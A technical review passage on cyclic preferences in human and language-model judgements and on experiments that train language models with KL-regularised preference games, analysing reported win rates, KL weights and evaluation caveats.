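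In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs from a set of five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 across the set as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, so a person might ignore that difference and choose the larger prize, but notice the difference between the two extremes and choose the gamble more likely to win. Tversky tested 18 students in a first session and selected eight who showed this tendency, several of whom then produced cycles in their most frequent choices. Because he selected for this tendency, the experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are.

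Iverson and Falmagne (1985) reanalysed Tversky's data with a corrected statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the datasets were consistent with people having rankings that vary from moment to moment but are always transitive. However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) used response times to separate preferences from noise, and concluded that noise could not explain some of the cycles in their data.

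### Cycles from pooling consistent people

The game does not need any individual to be intransitive, because pooling consistent rankings can produce a cycle, as in the three-annotator example. There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. In any one ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true. Averaging over people gives

P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) + P(C≻A) ≤ 2.

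The three majorities of 2/3 in the three-annotator cycle add up to 2, the highest sum that pooling annotators with transitive preferences can produce. If the sum is above 2, some people must have chosen in a cycle themselves. The same limit applies to one person whose ranking varies, so Regenwetter and colleagues could use it to test whether inconsistent choices came from transitive preferences.

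May's students also produced a cycle as a group, preferring A to B by 39 to 23, B to C by 57 to 5, and C to A by 33 to 29. The three majority shares add up to 2.08. Pooling alone cannot explain this, because the sum could not exceed 2 if every student's preferences were transitive. This famous group cycle depends on the 17 students who individually chose in a cycle. Among the other 45, the majorities are transitive, since B beats A by 23 to 22 and both beat C.

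Elections provide some evidence about pooling on a larger scale. Adrian van Deemen (2014) collected published studies of 265 elections and found a Condorcet paradox in 25 of them (9.4%). Voters choosing between candidates may differ a good deal from labellers choosing between summaries, and published cases may not be typical.

There is much less evidence of cycles in human preferences over language-model responses. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* says that cycles have been observed in human preference data, but the works it cites are the study by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues and a 2023 review of problems with RLHF by Casper and colleagues. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. Many datasets cannot reveal cycles because they contain only one pair of responses per prompt, and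 a cycle needs at least three responses with all three pairs compared. Separating pooled cycles from individual ones also requires a record of who made each choice.

Data cleaning can also remove cycles. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of reward models and their data, treats cycles as inconsistent labels, and its pipeline corrects or down-weights comparisons that contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible if the labels are mistakes, but if a cycle comes from groups with different tastes, the pipeline removes information that a general preference model could use. Cycle counts from the cleaned data will then be too low.

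### How many cycles noise produces

Most studies count a cycle when three recorded verdicts are circular, but random choice also produces circular verdicts. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge who tosses a coin each time produces a cycle in 25% of triples. Labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, produce cycles in 12.7% of triples if each pair gets one verdict. A rate between 10% and 25% is therefore compatible with transitive majorities. Even the three-annotator cycle gives circular verdicts only a third of the time when a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair. To find out whether the majorities are cyclic, researchers need repeated verdicts on the same pairs.

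Statistical tests of the Bradley–Terry model do not establish whether preferences are intransitive either. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits preferences into a part that follows from one score per item and a cyclic part. A significant lack of fit means that the cyclic part is not zero. The preferences are intransitive only if this part is large enough to outweigh the differences in score. The earlier example with majorities of 51%, 60% and 99% fits the Bradley–Terry model badly, yet its majorities are transitive.

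### Cycles in language-model judges

Language models now supply many of the preferences used in training and evaluation, and it is practical to ask them about every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow requests. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the judge's probabilities. They counted an instruction as non-transitive if the three averaged preferences were inconsistent.

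| The three models compared | Non-transitive, GPT-4-Turbo | Non-transitive, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First well ahead of second, second well ahead of third | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| First well ahead, second and third similar | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| First and second similar, third well behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 20.87% |

The rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo are close to the 25% that coin tosses would give, whatever the quality of the models, largely because its preferences depend on answer order. For more than 96% of the instructions, swapping the two answers reversed at least one of its three preferences. Order influenced GPT-4-Turbo less, and averaging over both orders reduced its non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with using a single random order. Some cycles remained even on instructions where no preference depended on order. Xu and colleagues suggest that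 the judge may then be applying different criteria to different pairs, much as May's students may have done.

Cycles almost disappear when we average over instructions. Xu and colleagues found none in the overall win rates among 20 models, with both answer orders averaged. They did find a milder departure from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72% of the time. Win rates on single instructions matter more for the preference game, because its equilibrium is defined separately for each prompt.

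Both judges are old by current standards, but a better judge does not necessarily have fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and a rate of 0.020 for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset. But it also found that asking the judge to reason step by step made pairwise verdicts more accurate but less transitive. Xu and colleagues likewise found more cycles with step-by-step reasoning, although it reduced the effect of answer order. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to remove non-transitive data before training a judge, describes the gains from six prompt templates as limited.

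Many of these cycles involve closely matched responses. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites another study from the same year in which ties accounted for 85–90% of transitivity violations and more capable judges were not consistently more transitive. It also cites evidence that judges mostly disagree with people on close pairs, where people also disagree with each other. A policy that always gives the same response loses little when the cycle consists of near-ties. If every majority in the cycle is 51%, that response still wins at least 49% of the time against each of the others.

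Cycle rates also depend on the judge, the task and how cycles are counted. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that cycle rates on SummEval, a set of summaries, differed widely between judges and between the qualities being judged. Judges that its statistical model rated as less reliable had more cycles, with a correlation of about 0.90, which suggests that many of the cycles are errors. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures both the share of triples that form a cycle and the share of documents with at least one cycle, which can differ greatly. Ten summaries of a document form 120 triples, so if every document has exactly one cycle, the first measure is 0.8% and the second is 100%.

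*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) compared cycles in language models' choices with cycles in simulated choices. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. As the number of items grew, the share of triples forming cycles stayed roughly constant for the language models but fell towards zero in simulations with evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores.

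This is weaker evidence against the Bradley–Terry model than it seems. Pokharel and colleagues varied the number of items by taking random subsets of the same households and patients. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole set, so the expected rate of cycles doesn't depend on the number of items, whatever produced the verdicts. In the simulation, each new item extended the range of scores, so most triples became easy. The experiments do show that having few cycles and producing stable rankings are different kinds of consistency. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen, which had the most on three of them, produced the most stable rankings from one run to the next.

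Even a genuine cycle may not affect which response is best. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that preferences without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. But a cycle among weaker responses can coexist with a Condorcet winner, and the original equilibrium always gives that winner. The most useful measurement for the preference game would therefore be how often the best available responses to a prompt form a cycle, and by what margins.

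### Preference models compared with reward models

A pairwise preference model reads both responses together, while a reward model scores them one at a time. If many human preferences are cyclic, the pairwise model should predict them better.

Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model on 92,820 comparisons of summaries, starting from the same type of 3-billion-parameter language model. Peak test accuracy was about 0.78 for the preference model and 0.76 for the reward model. The test set contained only high-confidence judgements, which probably left out many of the close pairs where cycles are most common.

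Ye and colleagues also trained both kinds of model from the same language models on the same data. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, which gives one better and one worse response to each prompt. The figures are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Starting model | Type | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Reward | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
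| Gemma 2B | Preference | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | Reward | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | Preference | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The preference model has a clear advantage in reasoning, which here means mathematics and code. On both kinds of chat, the two types of model differ by a point or less, and the reward model is sometimes ahead. Ye and colleagues tuned the training settings mainly for the reward model, so they expect the preference model could do better still. They also note that the training data contained little mathematics or code, and suggest that preference models may generalise better to unfamiliar tasks.

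More recent results are mixed. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025) represents each response as a list of numbers, much like the bilinear model, and reports higher RewardBench scores than a Bradley–Terry reward model. The Skywork models use ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards, and their developers reported leading results on seven reward-model benchmarks in 2025. These models were trained on a very large, carefully cleaned dataset, so this is not a comparison on equal data, but it does show that models that give each response a single score could achieve the best benchmark results of the time.

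Ranking responses with a pairwise model also takes a lot of computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, so ranking 64 responses involves 2,016 pairs with a pairwise model but only 64 scores with a reward model. A knockout tournament, which Ye and colleagues use to pick the best of four responses, needs only three comparisons. But if three responses form a cycle and the preferred response wins each comparison, the one that sits out the first round wins the tournament.

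### Why higher accuracy does not show intransitivity

The RewardBench results cannot be evidence of cycles in the benchmark's preferences, because each prompt has only one pair of responses and a reward function can reproduce every label by scoring the better response higher. The preference model gained most on reasoning tasks, even though the labels there mostly separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which is a transitive preference.

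A simpler explanation is that comparing two answers is easier than scoring each one alone. If two programs differ in one line, a model that sees both can focus on that line, while a reward model has to score each program as a whole. Suppose the true difference in quality is 1. A reward model that scores each response with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 ranks the pair correctly 76% of the time. A model that estimates the difference directly, with an error of the same standard deviation, is right 84% of the time. This eight-point gain is about as large as the one in reasoning, although the preferences in this example are transitive.

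Cycles would have to be common to produce gains of this size. In the three-annotator cycle, the best pairwise model agrees with a random annotator 67% of the time and the best reward model 56%, a difference of 11 points. If 8% of triples formed such cycles and the rest fitted a reward perfectly, the pairwise model's overall advantage would be less than one point. Even the two-point difference on summaries would require cycles in about 18% of triples.

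Ye and colleagues also suggest that the typical accuracy of Bradley–Terry models, around 70%, may reflect the complexity of human preferences. Disagreement among labellers is enough to explain this accuracy. If 70% of labellers favour the better response in every pair, no model can predict individual choices with more than 70% accuracy, even if the majority preferences are transitive.

A more direct test would give each response the score that best reproduces the pairwise model's predictions, then measure how much accuracy drops on new human choices when those scores replace the pairwise model. A small drop would mean the pairwise model's advantage came from easier comparison, and that a better-trained reward model could match it. A large drop on triples that many people had judged would be evidence for cycles. The test has to use human choices because a pairwise model can have cycles of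 its own, as the judges in these studies do.

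## Experiments on language models

Training a real language model violates most of the conditions the proofs assume, so only experiments can show how well the preference game works in practice. The two papers that introduced the regularised objective each included an experiment. Both experiments are still useful because they varied the choice of opponent and the weight on the KL penalty, which later work mostly did not vary.

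### Summaries of Reddit posts

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They started by fine-tuning T5X-L on example summaries and used the result as the reference policy. The payoff came from the 3-billion-parameter preference model described earlier. Training ran for 10,000 steps with τ = 0.008, chosen from four values between 0.005 and 0.02.

The experiments mainly varied the opponent. As in Nash-MD, the opponent was a mixture of the current and reference policies, but the weight on the reference was set independently of τ. A weight of 0 is pure self-play, and a weight of 1 means the policy always plays against the reference. The baseline was reward-based RLHF, with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

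PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The researchers also ran the comparisons with the preference model from training. The table shows how often each policy beat the RLHF baseline.

| Weight on the reference in the opponent | Win rate, judged by PaLM 2 | Win rate, judged by the training preference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
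| 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| 1 (fixed reference) | 14.8% | 16.7% |

The 95% margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points for PaLM 2 and 3.2 points for the training model. (The paper labels the last column as regularised preferences, but the figures are probably plain win rates. One policy in the same set of results scores 0.986 against the reference, and with τ = 0.008 no policy could score more than about 0.96 after paying its own penalty.)

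The best policy was trained mostly against itself, with the reference policy mixed into its opponent at a weight of 0.125. It won at least 53% of the time against each of the other 13 policies in the study. But as the weight changes, the PaLM 2 results fall from 59.8% to 51.9% and rise again to 56.1%, which is more than the margin of error explains. That margin covers the choice of posts and summaries but not variation between training runs. Because the study trained only one policy per setting, it is uncertain whether a slightly mixed opponent is better than self-play. Training against a fixed opponent did much too badly for variation between runs to explain.

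Munos and colleagues suggest that the policy trained against the fixed reference overfitted to that opponent. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy was also worse than the others at beating the reference. It won 93.3% of the time according to the training preference model, compared with 98.6% for the policy with a weight of 0.125. At τ = 0.008, a win rate 5.3 points lower is worth accepting only if the divergence from the reference is at least 6.6 nats lower. The paper does not give the divergences, so the policy may have stayed much closer to the reference, or 10,000 steps may have been too few.

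The researchers also tried opponents whose parameters were a moving average of past ones. The two averaged policies won 47.7% and 51.0% of the time against RLHF, so averaging brought no clear benefit.

Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment was not meant to show that one method is better than another. RLHF and the game relied on two separately trained models of human preference, and one of these may have been better. The researchers also used the same settings for all the game algorithms instead of tuning each one. The KL penalty probably constrained RLHF somewhat more tightly, because RLHF used a weight of 0.05, while τ = 0.008 in the game is roughly equivalent to an RLHF weight of 0.032 when responses are nearly tied.

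### Three KL weights and an online run

Ye and colleagues started from Zephyr-SFT-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and took prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. A preference model based on Llama 3 8B replaced human labellers. In the first experiment, the starting model generated two responses to each of 60,000 prompts, the preference model chose between them, and the researchers used IPO to train a policy on the results.

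The experiments used three KL weights. The weight is written as η in the experiments but as 1/η in the paper's formal objective. The Llama-based model judged the head-to-head contests on 3,000 new prompts. For AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with its own, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Model | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the model with weight 0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
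|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 12.1% | 4.63 |
| KL weight 1.0 | 71.0% | 23.0% | 6.55 |
| KL weight 0.5 | 79.5% | 32.7% | 6.86 |
| KL weight 0.1 | 87.9% | 50% | 9.36 |

A weaker penalty did better on every measure. The best weight was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller one might have done better. Small differences are not very reliable, because the published win rates are inconsistent. The table gives the model with weight 1.0 a 71.0% win rate against the starting model, and the published results also give the starting model a 23.1% win rate against that model. These should add up to 100%, but they add up to 94.1%.

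These KL weights are effectively much smaller than their nominal values. Ye and colleagues found that IPO usually failed to converge when they used the log-probability of a whole response, so they divided it by the number of tokens. For two responses of 200 tokens each, this is equivalent to dividing the KL weight by 200, so a nominal weight of 0.1 corresponds to τ = 0.0005 in the formal objective.

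In the second experiment, the researchers collected data online in three rounds. Each round, they retrained a preference model on all the verdicts so far and trained a new policy from the starting model by self-play. To play the enhancer, they sampled four responses from the current policy and kept the winner of a knockout tournament among them. The final policy beat the offline IPO model 78% of the time and scored 17.67 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.36 for offline IPO and 9.33 for offline DPO.

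It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the game. Unlike offline IPO, the online run had fresh responses, a choice among four candidates, repeated updates to the preference model and an opponent that changed during training. An online version of DPO with the same data budget would have been a more informative baseline.

### Later experiments

Three later papers tested algorithms described in the section on computing the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues tested INPO. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the method that replaces its reference policy after each round. Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO against several other methods for solving the same game. In the table, "iterative DPO" means DPO repeated on new responses from the current policy. SPPO is a self-play method for the game without KL terms.

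| Experiment | Starting model | Source of preferences | Reference policy and KL weight | Main comparison | Judge | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Preference model, 8B | Fixed, 0.0017 | Iterative DPO and SPPO | GPT-4 Turbo | 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.5% and 32.8% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization, safety | Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | Preference model, 2B | Replaced each round, 0.2 | Same method without self-play | GPT-4o | Beat the starting model on 79.5% of questions, against 30.1% |
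| Magnetic Preference Optimization, general ability | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | Preference model, 8B | Replaced each round, 0.3 | Starting model | Automatic scoring on six benchmarks | Average of 33.95, against 33.16 |
| EGPO | Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | Preference model, 2B | Fixed | Five other game algorithms | The training preference model | Beat the reference 77.4% of the time, against 55% to 73% |

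The KL weights in the table are on different scales. Wang and colleagues credit the win probability to every token of a response, so their weights of 0.2 and 0.3 restrain the model much less than the same values of τ would in J.

The INPO experiment is the best controlled of these for comparing the game with DPO, because both methods started from the same model and collected new responses over three rounds. For each prompt, the current policy generated eight responses, and training used the best and the worst. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods twice, choosing these two responses once with a Bradley–Terry reward model and once with a pairwise preference model.

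| Method | Preferences from | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

Both columns show win rates, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 rates are adjusted for length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4.

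With the reward model, INPO scored 9.3 points higher than iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and switching to the preference model added another 5.0. A reward model cannot produce cycles, so about two thirds of the total gain came in a setting where the main theoretical reason for the game does not apply. The remaining third could reflect cycles or the greater accuracy of pairwise comparison. On Arena-Hard, an even larger share of the gain, 10.5 of 13.6 points, came with the reward model.

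So INPO's loss function seems to help for some other reason. One possibility is that it keeps each new policy near the previous one as well as near the reference, which makes a sequence of updates more stable. Another possibility is that INPO was tuned more than the baselines. The paper describes a search over five values of INPO's step-size setting but no search for the baselines, which the researchers implemented from published code.

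The experiment also departs from the theory in how it chooses responses. The proof that INPO's loss leads to the intended update requires two responses drawn at random from the current policy. The experiment instead uses the best and worst of eight, which makes the difference between them larger and the training signal clearer, but generally changes which policy minimises the loss. The scores are therefore stronger evidence for a practical training recipe inspired by the game than for the claim that moving towards the regularised equilibrium improves a model.

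Other abilities did not generally decline as win rates rose. INPO raised the average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following from 55.5 to 60.0, compared with 58.8 for iterative DPO. When Zhang and colleagues started instead from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already been through RLHF, the average barely changed (57.8 to 57.9), and the score for following explicit instructions fell from 47.6 to 42.6. INPO also had a smaller lead on AlpacaEval 2 with this starting model, scoring 41.8 against 39.2 for SPPO and 35.4 for iterative DPO.

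### Algorithms and their implementations

Zhou and colleagues applied every method they compared to the same preference game, so their experiment tests the algorithms more directly. They trained a model with each one for 10 epochs (passes through the prompts) on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They then took each algorithm's two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference and compared these checkpoints with one another.

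EGPO's better checkpoint beat the reference 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD, 72.8% for online mirror descent and 71.9% for Magnetic Preference Optimization. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat Nash-MD 53% to 56% of the time, but its lead over Magnetic Preference Optimization was only 1 to 3 points.

Zhou and colleagues implemented Nash-MD with an online IPO loss, and also ran the policy-gradient version that Munos and colleagues had used. The IPO version beat the policy-gradient version about 70% of the time. Both play against a mixture of the current and reference policies, so the loss and training code mattered far more than the choice between Nash-MD and EGPO.

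Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in their safety experiments, where they tried two versions of their method that are equivalent in theory. One has the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, and the other subtracts it from the reward. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, with lower scores meaning safer responses. Over three rounds, the score fell from 6.37 to −11.38 with the first version and to −4.81 with the second. The KL weights also differed by a factor of ten (0.2 and 0.02), so the placement of the penalty may not be the only cause. Still, when supposedly equivalent versions differ this much, a single comparison between two methods is weak evidence about their objectives.

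Zhou and colleagues also report non-transitive behaviour in their preference model. Magnetic Preference Optimization had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference, yet beat Nash-MD directly. These results are still transitive, since Magnetic Preference Optimization beat both Nash-MD and the reference, and Nash-MD beat the reference. They do depart slightly from the Bradley–Terry model, which would predict that Magnetic Preference Optimization wins 49% of the time against Nash-MD, when it actually won between 51% and 54%.

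### Measured effects of τ

Ye and colleagues found that weaker penalties gave better results. To test whether removing the penalty altogether would be better still, Zhang and colleagues ran INPO with τ set to zero.

| Preferences from | AlpacaEval 2, τ = 0 | AlpacaEval 2, τ = 0.0017 | Arena-Hard, τ = 0 | Arena-Hard, τ = 0.0017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 35.4 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Preference model | 41.6 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 |

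The penalty helped in all four comparisons, and in two more on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of ten. The Arena-Hard gains are between 1.0 and 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues call this margin clear, but a single Arena-Hard score has a standard error of about two points, so the consistency of the gains is more persuasive than their size.

INPO also penalises moving away from the current policy, and this second penalty stayed in place when τ was zero. With exact updates, three rounds could change the log-ratio between two responses by up to 600 nats without the reference penalty and by up to 422 nats with it. Neither limit restrains a language model much, so a large difference in scores would have been surprising.

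The experiments favour a small τ. Munos and colleagues chose 0.008, INPO used 0.0017, and the best weight in Ye and colleagues' comparison was equivalent to about 0.0005 for a 200-token response. At these values, the equilibrium's divergence from the reference could be as high as 62.5, 300 and 1,000 nats respectively. The settings researchers prefer therefore provide almost none of the theoretical protection against errors in the preference model.

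The experiments may underestimate the value of a stronger penalty, though. The model that judged the contests between KL weights had also labelled the training data, so a policy could win by learning that model's systematic errors. The AlpacaEval 2 scores came from a different judge and were also highest with the weakest penalty, but neither measure is designed to detect the rare harmful responses or loss of variety that the penalty is partly meant to prevent.

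### Replacing the reference policy

Wang and colleagues provide the main test of updating the reference policy. In their safety experiment, they divided the prompts into three rounds and replaced both the reference and the opponent with the current policy at the end of each. On PKU-SafeRLHF the harm score fell from 6.37 to −3.76, then −8.96, then −11.38. GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model on 51.8% of questions after one round and 79.5% after three, with the rest split between losses and ties. (The percentages fit a test of 83 questions, so each could easily be off by several points.)

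Wang and colleagues also trained a version without self-play on the same number of prompts. It ended with a harm score of −4.18, barely better than one round of the full method, and GPT-4o preferred it to the starting model on only 30.1% of questions. They conclude that a policy trained on general preferences can overfit to its opponent and that self-play is necessary to prevent this. The result agrees with the poor performance of the fixed opponent in the Reddit experiment.

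However, replacing the opponent and the reference together makes it hard to tell which one mattered. A new reference lets the policy move further without a larger KL penalty, even if the opponent stays the same. When Wang and colleagues kept the reference fixed throughout training in a separate test, the results were clearly worse. This shows that updating the reference helped, but it does not show that the original equilibrium is a better target than the regularised one. Since several rounds have much the same effect as one round with a lower KL weight, a fairer control would keep the original reference and reduce the weight to about a third.

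Safety was also an easy case. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is a single, well-defined quality, which makes progress easy to measure. When people all judge by one quality, their combined preferences are unlikely to form cycles, so the two equilibria would probably favour similar responses, and a policy could improve just by moving further in the same direction.

The gains in general ability were much smaller. Over four rounds, the average on six benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95, and three quarters of that increase came in the first round, before the researchers first replaced the reference policy. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose rankings closely match human votes, the method did better than iterative DPO and PPO (the standard algorithm for reward-based RLHF). This comparison is fairer than most because the baselines' reward model was trained on the same data as the preference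 model and was about as accurate.

### When the judge also trained the model

None of these papers used human judges to evaluate the final models. Language models did most of the judging, and in two cases the judge had also supplied the preferences for training. Reusing the training judge can inflate the win rate. In the Reddit experiment, the self-play policy beat RLHF 74.1% of the time when judged by the preference model used in training, but only 48.9% of the time when judged by PaLM 2.

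A policy trained against a preference model learns that model's preferences, including its errors. The RLHF policy was trained against a different model, so it was at a disadvantage when the preference model compared the two policies. PaLM 2 has its own biases, but neither policy was trained on them.

The 78% win rate in Ye and colleagues' online experiment probably overstates the improvement, because the model that judged the responses had also labelled the training data. AlpacaEval 2 gives separate evidence that the model improved, since its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had no part in the training and the score still nearly doubled. Zhou and colleagues have a better reason for judging responses with the model that labelled their data, because they treat it as the true P and want to know which algorithm best solves the resulting game. It is the correct judge for that question, but a 2-billion-parameter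 model's judgements cannot show that people would prefer EGPO's responses.

Using a different judge still leaves some problems. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent on AlpacaEval 2, and language-model judges have their own biases and cyclic preferences. A policy that wins by writing in a style most language-model judges favour would do well in nearly all these tests.

### How far a trained policy can be exploited

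Solving the preference game should give a policy that no opponent can beat by much. Most experiments instead measure how often a policy beats one or a few fixed opponents, which is closer to the aim of IPO. A policy with a high score on AlpacaEval 2 often beats GPT-4 Turbo, but it could still lose badly to another model.

In their cross-comparisons, Munos and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues each found one policy that won at least half the time against every other policy in the study. It was the policy with a reference weight of 0.125 in the first study and EGPO in the second. But the other policies were not trained to beat the winner, so these comparisons only partly test whether it can be beaten. In the Reddit experiment, policies trained from the reference policy beat it up to 99% of the time, which shows how much such training can matter.

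Zhou and colleagues calculated the duality gap only in simulations small enough to find exact best responses. For a language model, we could try to estimate the sum Z in the best-response formula by sampling from the reference policy. But with τ = 0.008, the terms can differ by a factor of exp(125), so a few responses missing from the sample could dominate the total.

A more practical test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new opponent against it, with the same KL penalty. The opponent's payoff minus 1/2 would be a lower bound on the policy's single-policy gap, because a better opponent might exist. Running this test on an INPO policy and an iterative DPO policy with similar divergence from the reference would show directly whether training on the game makes a model harder to exploit. For each policy, the test would take about as much compute as another training run.

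### Use in released models

The experiments described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters. TRL, an open-source library for training language models, includes the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, and Zhou and colleagues have released their code for EGPO. No major developer is known to have named the KL-regularised preference game as a training objective in the technical report for a released model. Such reports often leave out details of preference training, so developers may use the objective, or parts of it such as self-play and pairwise judges, without saying so.
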